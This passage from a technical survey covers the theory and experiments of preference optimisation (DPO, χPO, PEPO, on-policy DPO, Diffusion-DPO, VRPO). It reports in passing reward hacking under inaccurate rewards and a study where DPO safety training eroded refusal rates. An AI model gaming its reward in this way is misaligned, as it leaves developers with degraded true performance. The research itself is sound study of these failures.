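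Im and Li checked the pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on statements that test for particular behaviours. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher noise rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two groups' embeddings were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. At a noise rate of ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information, so expected accuracy is 50%.

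The theorem concerns only which response the model favours relative to the reference model. Random flips still distort the reward, even with unlimited data. At ε = 0.2, B appears to beat A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.667, so the apparent reward gap is 0.405 instead of 0.693. The KL-regularised target then moves less far from the reference model, much as if the developer had chosen a larger β. Flips also introduce a slight triangle-curl, because the apparent gaps from A to B and from B to C add to 0.811, while the apparent gap from A to C is 0.754.

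### Coverage

A trained model chooses which responses to give, so its value depends on how well the data represent those choices. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient. If the compared responses come from a distribution π_data, the coefficient of a model π is

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_data(y | x)],

where the average runs over the responses that π produces. A high coefficient means poor coverage. In the three-response example, with data from the reference model, the coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself, 1.36 for the β = 1 target and 5 for a model that always answers C. A model that always gave a response with a reference probability of one in a million would have a coefficient of one million.

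*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Under single-policy concentrability, the number of comparisons needed to perform nearly as well as a given model depends on that model's coefficient. Under all-policy concentrability, it depends on the largest coefficient of any model in the family, even if the data cover the given model well. Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, generally has only the all-policy guarantee.

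This happens because training can favour bad responses that won their comparisons by chance. Suppose the data include 1,000 different bad responses, each in a single comparison that it has a 10% chance of winning. About 100 will win. The DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit rewards of these winners grow, so training may make the model more likely to produce any of them. To rule this out, the dataset would need enough comparisons of every response that some model in the family might favour. Huang and colleagues call the resulting decline in quality overoptimisation and argue that better algorithms can prevent much of it without new data.

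### χ² regularisation

The KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation because the target multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the gibberish response D has a reference probability of 0.01, every other response has a reward of 0, and a few lucky verdicts give D a fitted reward of 5. At β = 0.5, the KL-regularised target gives D a probability of 99.6%.

Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over responses from the reference model. Expanding the square shows that this average equals C(π) − 1 when the data come from the reference model, so the penalty grows as coverage gets worse.

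By the rule for general divergences in f-DPO, adding half the χ² divergence to the KL divergence changes DPO's log-ratio from log(π/π₀) to

log(π/π₀) + π/π₀.

Huang and colleagues call the method χPO and describe it as a one-line change to DPO. For a large reward, the ratio π/π₀ grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the example with D, the target's probability of gibberish falls from 99.6% to 8.7%. But the penalty is the same whether a rare response's estimated reward is high by luck or because the response is excellent, so it would limit the probability of an excellent rare response just as much.

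Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, restate the guarantee. Compared with any model π, the expected reward that χPO loses is at most of order

e^(2R) √(C(π) log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where R is the range of the rewards and |Π| is the number of models in the family. The bound depends on the coefficient of the comparison model alone. In the three-response example, competing with "always C" takes about 3.7 times as many comparisons as competing with the β = 1 target. If the developer doesn't know C(π) when setting the penalty, its square takes its place.

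The guarantee assumes an exact Bradley–Terry reward and responses drawn from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve single-policy concentrability for general preferences, where the aim is a Nash equilibrium. Intuitively, an equilibrium model must perform well against opponents that the data may not cover.

### When the source of the responses is unknown

Many developers train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. With such data, a χ² penalty relative to the reference model no longer measures how well the data cover a response.

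Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, uses disagreement between models as the warning sign instead. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style model on each with a slightly cautious loss. It then rescales each model's probabilities for the prompt, takes the lowest probability any model gives each response, and normalizes the results to sum to one. If a bad response won one comparison by luck, only one subset contains that comparison. Three models might then give the response probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01, and PEPO would take 0.01.

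For finite sets of X prompts and A responses, they prove that PEPO's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is at most the smaller of

√(C(π) e^R X A² / n) and C∞(π) e^R X A² / (βn),

up to constants and logarithms. C∞(π) is the largest value of π/π_data for any response, which is at least as large as the average C(π). Under the first bound, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Under the second, which is better when β is large and coverage is fairly even, it takes only twice as many. PEPO doesn't need to know π_data or C(π), but it does need an exact Bradley–Terry reward.

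The bound treats every response as a separate item, and A² is enormous for a language model. The theory also requires training an impractical number of models. Even for one prompt with three responses, it requires 19 at 95% confidence, while the experiments worked with two or three. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a similar method can have a guarantee for general model families when π_data is unknown.

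In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best model. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an added imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

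These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates at each method's best epoch, so they don't show whether a developer would have known when to stop training. The PEPO results also come from a version that combines the models one token at a time, which is faster than the method in the theorem but not equivalent to it.

### Fresh samples from the current model

PEPO and χPO use a fixed dataset carefully, but neither can learn much about responses that are rare in it. On-policy training adds information by drawing new responses from the model as it improves and having a judge compare them.

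Suppose an excellent response has probability 0.001 under the reference model and 0.5 under the target. Among 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference model, only about 20 compare it with a different response. Those 20 may be enough to show that it is good, but not how good. If the updated model gives it probability 0.3, about 4,200 of the next 10,000 pairs, sampled from the updated model, will compare it with a different response. The update also reduces the target's coverage coefficient from 250 to 1.2.

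Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this improvement can sustain itself. In each round of their version of DPO, the current model generates a new batch of pairs, and the developer fits a new model to that batch. A better model produces data with better coverage, which makes the next model more accurate.

They assume an exact Bradley–Terry reward, a judge who follows it, and a family of models of the form

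π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(θ · φ(x, y)),

where φ is a fixed list of features and the weights θ lie within a distance R of zero. The target must belong to this family and vary in every feature direction. Their coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under the target and under the sampling model. Let C be its worst value for any sampling model whose weights are within R of the target's, and let ε be the acceptable error in θ. When β is about 1/R, the requirements are as follows, ignoring constants and most logarithms:

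- Any method that uses only pairs from the reference model needs at least C/ε² comparisons in the worst case.
- On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), spread over about log(R/ε) rounds.

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000,000 comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed for every gain in precision in offline learning, but mostly adds comparisons at the start in on-policy learning. The lower bound is consistent with the guarantees for χPO and PEPO, which still depend on the coverage of the target but not on that of other models.

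On-policy training still needs a first batch of about C comparisons, because the reference model has to produce good responses before a judge can reward them. It also depends heavily on the judge, because if an AI judge is biased, the model converges to the biased preferences.

Every round must keep the original reference model in the loss, because using the latest model as the reference at the same β would count the reward again each round. In the three-response example, two perfect rounds at β = 1 would produce the β = 0.5 target, and further rounds would approach a model that always answers C.

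Kim and colleagues also show how to remove the dependence on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to make the comparisons informative about every feature. Two rounds are enough, each with about dR²/ε² comparisons for d features. The error is now weighted most heavily toward features that vary under the target. Constructing the fixed distribution requires solving a separate optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of responses but not for all the texts a language model could write.

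## What training converges to

The guarantees for DPO and its on-policy version assume that training finds the model with the lowest loss. In practice, training stops after a limited number of gradient steps, and "convergence" can mean that the loss has settled, that the parameters have stopped moving, or that the probabilities of the model's responses have stopped changing. Users notice only the last, and it does not follow from a settled loss. For example, when one response wins every comparison, the loss settles but the ratio of the winning response's probability to the losing response's keeps growing.

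### The DPO gradient

For one record, let u be the implicit reward of the winner y⁺ minus that of the loser y⁻. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of log π(y⁺ | x) and log π(y⁻ | x) with respect to the model's parameters.

1. The loss is −log σ(u), and its derivative with respect to u is −σ(−u).
2. The lead u is β(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)) plus a constant from the reference model, so its gradient is β(g⁺ − g⁻).
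3. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is −βσ(−u)(g⁺ − g⁻).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the winner's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the loser's from 0.5 to 0.005, the loss at β = 1 drops from 0.693 to 0.095, although other responses now have 97.5% of the probability.

The formula seems to push the winner up, so it is not obvious how the winner can fall. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters. To first order, a small step of size η changes the winner's log-probability by

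ηβσ(−u)(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻).

This is negative when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖², which happens if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. Pushing the loser down then lowers the winner by more than the direct push raises it. The gap between them still widens, at a rate proportional to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖².

If each response had its own adjustable score, as in a table, a training step on a single pair would always make the winning response more likely. Its log-probability would increase in proportion to 1 − π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x), which is positive.

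### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Researchers earlier attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues found it even with a single prompt and one-token responses. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that embedding and the token's own vector. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which raises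 the score of any token whose vector points in a similar direction.

For example, suppose the token "No" has the number −1, "Never" has −2 and "Yes" has 1. The number for "No" minus the number for "Never" is 1, so training increases the hidden embedding.

| Increase in the hidden embedding | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.023 | 0.469 | 0.313 |
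| 2 | 0.128 | 0.002 | 0.870 | 0.127 |

Real training also changes the tokens' own lists, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on the balance between the two effects.

In experiments with three language models, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes". The size of the fall therefore doesn't show whether it did any harm.

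For longer responses, the theory treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter. It leads to the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. This has the same form as the condition on gradients above, and a high score predicts a fall. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the group's CHES score, the more the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other had no such predictive value.

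*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed that one gradient step on a single pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, with a negligible effect on unrelated responses. The paper suggests this spillover as a possible cause of displacement.

### When refusals lead to compliance

The effect is most worrying in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained two chat models with DPO. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, much like "No" and "Never".

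On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on test prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain them. Razin and colleagues think displacement may usually be benign in ordinary instruction-following, where DPO often works well.

Three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. One adds an imitation term, −log π(y⁺ | x), so that the loss depends on the winner's own probability as well as the gap between winner and loser. Another trains on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models. The third trains only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and it raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did. This filtering discards most of the data, though. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about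 as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding pairs of similar responses. It attributes the problem to the margin-based loss rather than to the pairs, which may still provide useful local information because a good small change to the model should make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also changes the training procedure, by nesting one optimisation problem inside another.

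### A penalty that resists displacement

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of displacement in the KL penalty. The DPO loss ignores responses outside the dataset, so it can also be derived from a weaker objective that penalises changes only in the probabilities of the compared responses. Under that objective, the model can move probability to an unseen response without penalty.

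Suppose some unseen response has at least as high a reward as any compared one. In the best solution, the ratio t = π/π₀ for every compared response is then at most the value that minimises its penalty. For the KL penalty, each response contributes t log t, weighted by its reference probability. The derivative, log t + 1, is zero at t = 1/e, so each compared response has at most 37% of its reference probability. This shows that the DPO loss permits displacement, but not that training causes it, because the intended target can minimise the same loss.

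Pipano and colleagues propose replacing t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The resulting SquaredPO loss uses (log t)/t instead of DPO's log-ratio. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on preferred and rejected summaries of Reddit posts and measured win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
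| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass over the training data lost more in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. Preferred responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

Part of the improvement may come from SquaredPO stopping sooner. All the runs used settings chosen for DPO, including β = 0.01. If the winner's probability stays the same and the loser's falls to 1/200 of its reference value, SquaredPO's lead is 10.6 and its weight σ(−u) is about 0.00002, while DPO's lead is 0.05 and its weight is still 0.49. A larger β would make DPO stop sooner too. SquaredPO also never beat the starting model by more than about a point, so the table is better evidence of stability than of improvement. Pipano and colleagues say their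 condition on the penalty is necessary for avoiding displacement, but they don't claim it is sufficient.

### How sampling changes the speed of convergence

Displacement occurs only when responses share parameters. When they don't, much more can be proved about what DPO converges to and how fast. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) study the tabular setting, where each response has its own parameter. They also assume an exact Bradley–Terry reward between 0 and 1, training that starts at the reference model, a particular step size, and exact gradients, which would require unlimited comparisons at every step.

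Shi and colleagues prove that if judges see all pairs equally often, the error in any pair's implicit reward gap is at most 0.588^T after T steps. This is linear convergence, in which each step multiplies the bound on the error by a constant, here 0.588. They also show that a different choice of pairs gives quadratic convergence, in which each step roughly squares the error.

1. A pair's contribution to the gradient depends on the true win probability minus the predicted one. For small errors this is about σ'(gap) × δ, where σ' is the slope of the logistic function.
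2. The slope is 0.25 for a gap of zero and 0.197 for a gap of 1. Under uniform sampling, DPO therefore corrects some pairs faster than others, and in general no single step size removes all the errors at once.
3. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/σ'(gap) cancels the slope. The right step size then removes the whole linear part of every error and leaves only terms of order δ².
4. Since 1/σ'(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u), a mixture achieves these proportions. Some pairs are uniform. In the others, one response has a probability proportional to e^r and its opponent a probability proportional to e^(−r).

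The ideal sampler needs the true reward, which the developer doesn't have. A practical version uses the model's implicit reward instead and is only slightly slower. The table gives the proven upper bounds on the error.

| Steps | Uniform pairs | Mixture, true reward | Mixture, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

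Uniform sampling would need 29 steps to match the last figure. Shi and colleagues also give an example with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1 in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly, so the difference is not only due to a loose proof.

In this setting, if the gaps converge, so does the model's behaviour. The model's shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is at most the average of δ over pairs with one response drawn from the target and the other from the current model. If δ is below 0.01 for every pair, the shortfall is also below 0.01. The uniform pairs include every response, so there are no uncompared responses where a large error could go undetected.

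Noise removes most of the advantage in speed. If each gradient has random errors of relative size ν, with ν below 1/576, both mixtures reach a root-mean-square error of at most 14ν after about log(1/ν) steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller error after that. At ν = 0.001, the bound is 0.014 after about seven steps. The version based on implicit rewards also has to reject some pairs with large predicted gaps. Shi and colleagues leave open the convergence rate for uniform sampling with noise. Noise could push the implicit gaps into the flat part of the logistic function, where corrections are slow.

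Kim and colleagues' result for on-policy DPO allows for finite batches of verdicts but assumes that each round ends at the exact minimiser of its loss. Neither result covers a real run, which has both finite batches and incomplete optimisation.

For language models, Shi and colleagues replaced the uniform pairs with pairs from the current model. They approximated the other pairs by mixing the current model's token scores with the reference model's. After three rounds, they measured win rates against the reference model on test prompts from two datasets.

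| Method | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain comes from on-policy sampling. The mixed sampler's further advantage of 0.9 points on Iterative-Prompt is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.7 across three seeds. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and determined the win rates, so the results don't show what other judges would prefer.

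### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

RLHF can stall for a different reason. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of responses that score above average. Write r̄ for the model's average reward on a prompt and g(y) for the gradient of log π(y | x). The gradient of expected reward is the average of

(r(x, y) − r̄) g(y)

over responses from the model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of g. If the reward hardly varies among the responses the model usually gives, the gradient must be small, however well the reward ranks them. At the start, the KL penalty adds nothing to the gradient, because the model equals the reference model.

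In the three-response example, with the gibberish response D at a reference probability of one in a million, compare these two fitted rewards:

| Fitted reward | D | A | B | C | Standard deviation under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Rough | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.338 |

The accurate reward ranks every pair correctly, but it uses nearly all its range on a response that the model almost never gives. The rough reward puts A above B, yet in a tabular model, one small step on it raises the true expected reward about 26 times as much as the same step on the accurate reward. The developer could multiply the accurate reward by 50, but that would change the target as much as dividing β by 50.

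*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small initial gradient can't grow quickly, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting model, averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. For tabular models, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a very high score to one good response.

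Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia 2.8B with several rewards on the same scale, treating a strong reward model as the ground truth. One reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. Another ranked just 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training on the perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built specifically to have low variance.

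High variance isn't enough without accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward rose less because its scores were inaccurate. Longer training on an inaccurate reward can lower the true reward, a failure known as reward hacking. The best reward model also depended on the starting model, because variance depends on which responses a model tends to give. Developers should therefore check a reward's variance and accuracy on responses from the model they will train. Low variance might also explain why Zhang and Ranganath's runs ended far from their optima, although their paper did not test this.

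### What a stationary-point theorem guarantees

For neural networks, convergence theorems usually guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example for a method called P²O. P²O multiplies each implicit reward in the DPO loss by the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability under the last snapshot of the model. It clips this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped margins, and adds a KL penalty.

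Suppose the loss is smooth, the gradient's length never exceeds G, and the step size η is small enough. If training takes K steps on each of T batches, the theorem says that the average squared gradient is at most

2(L₀ − L*) / (ηTK) + Kε²G²,

where L₀ is the initial loss and L* the lowest possible one. More batches shrink the first term but not the second. With the paper's settings of K = 3 and ε = 0.15, the second term is 0.0675G². The theorem therefore allows a typical gradient of about a quarter of the maximum length, even after unlimited training.

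The assumptions are doubtful too. Clipping and taking a minimum make the loss non-smooth. The bound also has no term for the randomness of small batches, as theorems about stochastic gradient descent normally do. And clipping does less than Liu and colleagues claim. In PPO, a clipped term has no gradient because the clipped ratio multiplies a fixed number. In P²O it multiplies the implicit reward, which still changes with the model, so a clipped pair can still have a gradient.

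In their experiments, training improved up to K = 3 and collapsed at K = 5, although their theory put the best value near 6.7. They attribute the gap to non-smoothness and to ratios drifting outside the clipping range. The models had at most 1 billion parameters and trained on 400 pairs from each dataset. The accuracy figures come from 100 held-out pairs, and nobody judged the quality of generated responses.

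Even an exact stationary point would reveal little about behaviour. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", once the hidden embedding has increased by 10, the weight on the DPO gradient is below 0.00005. By that measure training has practically converged, but the model answers "Yes" almost every time, although the only comparison favoured "No". Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 doesn't prevent this. The divergence can't exceed ln 10, so the penalty never exceeds 0.23, and the total loss keeps falling as the probability of "Yes" approaches 1.

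## Losses for diffusion models, whose likelihood cannot be computed

All the losses so far need the probability the model gives a response. For a language model that writes one token at a time, this is the product of the token probabilities, but for a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, it cannot be computed. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise in partly noised images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. An enormous number of paths can lead to the same image, so the image's probability is an intractable integral over all of them. DPO needs this probability for both images in a pair, under both the trained model and the reference model.

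In 2023, Wallace, Dang and colleagues proposed a substitute called Diffusion-DPO, which replaces log-probabilities with errors in predicting noise.

### From denoising paths to denoising errors

For a fixed prompt, let y be a finished image. After t of T noising steps, it becomes y_t = a_t y + b_t ε, where ε is normally distributed noise, a_t falls with t and b_t rises. A path is the whole sequence from y to pure noise. The derivation below follows Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Linear-DPO*, and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025).

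1. Penalise the KL divergence between paths instead of between images. It is at least as large, because two models can produce the same images along different paths. The new objective is therefore a lower bound on the original one.
2. Apply DPO's algebra to paths. An image's implicit reward becomes β times the average of log(π(path)/π₀(path)) over the paths by which the trained model could have reached it. This is exact for the new objective.
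3. Nobody can easily sample those paths, so draw paths by adding noise to the finished image instead. This is an approximation, and it can err in either direction.
4. Split the log-ratio of a path into a sum over its T steps, which equals T times the average over a randomly chosen step. This is exact.
5. Move the average over steps and noise outside the logistic loss. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the result at least as large as before, so training now minimises an upper bound.
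6. Treat each denoising step as a normal distribution with the same variance in both models. The average log-ratio then reduces exactly to a difference between squared errors.
7. Replace the weight on these errors, which depends on t, with a constant ω. This is another approximation.

Let d(y) be the trained model's squared error in predicting the noise added to y, and d₀(y) the reference model's. The result is

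loss = −log σ(−βTω [(d(y⁺) − d₀(y⁺)) − (d(y⁻) − d₀(y⁻))]).

Each training step needs only a pair of images, one noise level and some random noise. The gradient lowers the error on the winner and raises it on the loser.

### What the minimiser can get wrong

The move to paths in step 1 does not by itself change the optimal distribution over images, provided that every path has the reward of the image it ends in and the model can represent any distribution over paths. The best path model is then π₀(path) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Summing over the paths that end in the same image y gives π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the usual KL-regularised target.

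Drawing the paths by adding noise causes a more serious problem. The average log-ratio then equals the difference between two evidence lower bounds (ELBOs), one for each model. An ELBO is the log-probability of the image minus a gap, which is the KL divergence from the noising paths to the model's own paths to that image. The difference between two ELBOs is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference between the log-probabilities. Training also lowers the loser's ELBO, which can widen the gap without reducing the image's probability. An upper bound would avoid this, but *DiPOD* (2026) explains that such a bound involves the logarithm of an average over entire paths and does not split into separate steps.

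Jensen's inequality can also change the minimiser. Suppose A and B from the three-response example are images that the network cannot distinguish at half the noise levels, so B's lead over A there is zero. At the other noise levels the lead is z, so the average lead over the whole path is z/2. The loss before step 5 is lowest at z = 1.386, which gives the correct lead of 0.693. The upper bound treats each noise level as a separate comparison, so it is lowest at z = 0.693. The whole-path lead is then 0.347, and the model predicts that B wins 59% of the time instead of 67%.

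If every pair behaved this way, training at β = 1 would produce the β = 2 target, which still favours A. The developer could compensate by halving β. But images with different layouts remain distinguishable at higher noise levels than images that differ only in texture, so different pairs would need different corrections.

Later work reduces some of these errors but does not prove that training reaches the KL-regularised target. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) records each image's starting noise, so only the intermediate steps need approximating. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which learns from ranked lists, gives a bound for a surrogate of the target rather than an exact guarantee. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models but uses the same noising paths, single random step and Jensen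 bound.

### Lower loss with worse denoising

According to Li and colleagues, the multiplier βTω can be around 2,500, so small changes in error have a large effect on the loss. Suppose both images start with an error of 0.100, and training raises the winner's to 0.101 and the loser's to 0.103. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007, even though the model now denoises both images worse. This resembles the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in language models. *PrefPI* (2026) describes a similar failure in an iterative version of Diffusion-DPO, which was unstable until its developers modified it.

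Li and colleagues are more concerned that the gradient fades too early. At a multiplier of 2,500, an advantage of 0.001 in error reduces the logistic weight from 0.5 to 0.08. Their method, Linear-DPO, replaces this weight with 0.5 − 0.2u, where u is the winner's lead, and keeps the new weight between a small positive constant and 1. Between those limits, this is the gradient of a squared loss, so the best lead for a pair is 2.5(2η − 1), a rescaled version of IPO's. The reference model also slowly follows the trained model, so training has no fixed KL-regularised target. Li and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier variants of Diffusion-DPO.

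Flow-matching models turn noise into an image along a deterministic path, so they have no step probabilities to compare. Li and colleagues replace this path with a random process that matches its distribution at each time. The steps are then normally distributed, and the loss has the same form as for diffusion models, with errors in predicted velocity instead of predicted noise.

### Language models that generate by diffusion

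Some language models, called masked diffusion models, generate text in a similar way. They start with every token hidden and reveal tokens in random order, predicting each from those already visible. The probability of an answer is its average probability over all possible orders, and even a ten-token answer has 3.6 million orders. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability in the DPO loss with an ELBO. For a model that reveals one token at a time, the ELBO is the average log-probability over orders.

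An example with a two-token answer shows how the substitution can fail.

| Model | Probability, first token revealed first | Probability, second token revealed first | True probability | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.25 | −1.61 |
| Trained | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.25 | −3.80 |

If this answer is the loser and nothing changes for the winner, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.693 to 0.106, even though neither answer's likelihood has changed.

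The ELBO is exact when all orders give the answer the same probability. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap negligible for a well-trained model, and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes the bound as tight in practice. But *GDSD* (2026) finds that substituting the ELBO for the likelihood in reinforcement learning introduces a bias that can make training collapse. Both views could be right. A pretrained model has learned every order from the same text, so the orders should roughly agree, but a loss that lowers the probability of some answers does not train the model to preserve that agreement.

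### Noise inside the logistic loss

Even the ELBO takes too much compute to calculate exactly, so developers estimate it from a few randomly masked copies of the answer. The winner's estimated lead is correct on average, but the loss computed from it is not, because the logistic loss is curved. The table shows the effect for B against A when the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount.

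| Error in the lead | Average loss when B wins, at the correct lead | Lead that minimises the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 0.693 |
| ±1 | 0.514 | 0.868 |
| ±2 | 0.806 | 1.443 |

Noise therefore changes which model is optimal under the loss, as well as making the gradient erratic. In the example with noise levels, the best lead was too small because training could reduce the variation by shrinking the lead. Here the noise doesn't depend on the lead, and the best lead becomes too large.

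Let V be the variance of the estimated lead for a pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average of √V over pairs, and that the estimate adds at most 4 times the average of V to the variance of a record's loss. The proof uses the fact that the slope of log σ never exceeds 1, so an error in the lead changes the loss by at most the size of that error. Both bounds can be tightened. The factor of 4 can be dropped, and because the curvature of log σ never exceeds 1/4, the bias for a pair is also at most V/8. For errors of ±1, the actual bias is 0.108, while the √V bound gives 1 and the V/8 bound gives 0.125.

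Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), lowers V in three ways.

- It uses more masked copies. With n copies at separate masking levels, the variance of each ELBO estimate is proportional to 1/n.
- It masks only one copy at each level. Variation between levels shrinks with the number of levels, so repeating a level wastes part of the budget.
- It uses the same masked copies for the trained and reference models. Their errors are then similar and largely cancel in the difference. At the start of training the models are identical, so the errors cancel completely.

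Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, on 350,000 preference pairs with n = 8. Its score rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard. They then varied the sampling.

| Sampling | Variance of the lead | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 44.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 copies | 2.2 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
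| 8 copies | 1.0 | 83.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 copies, all at one masking level | 7.3 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 copies, not shared between models | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

Most of the Arena-Hard gain appeared with one copy, so it came from preference training rather than lower variance. Extra copies helped more on GSM8K. The run without sharing had about a thousand times the variance of the matching run with sharing, yet it lost only 0.8 points on GSM8K and had the best Arena-Hard score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate copies may expose the model to more varied data. VRPO only makes the estimate of the ELBO more precise, so it does not change the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability.

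### Correcting biased labels with DeDPO

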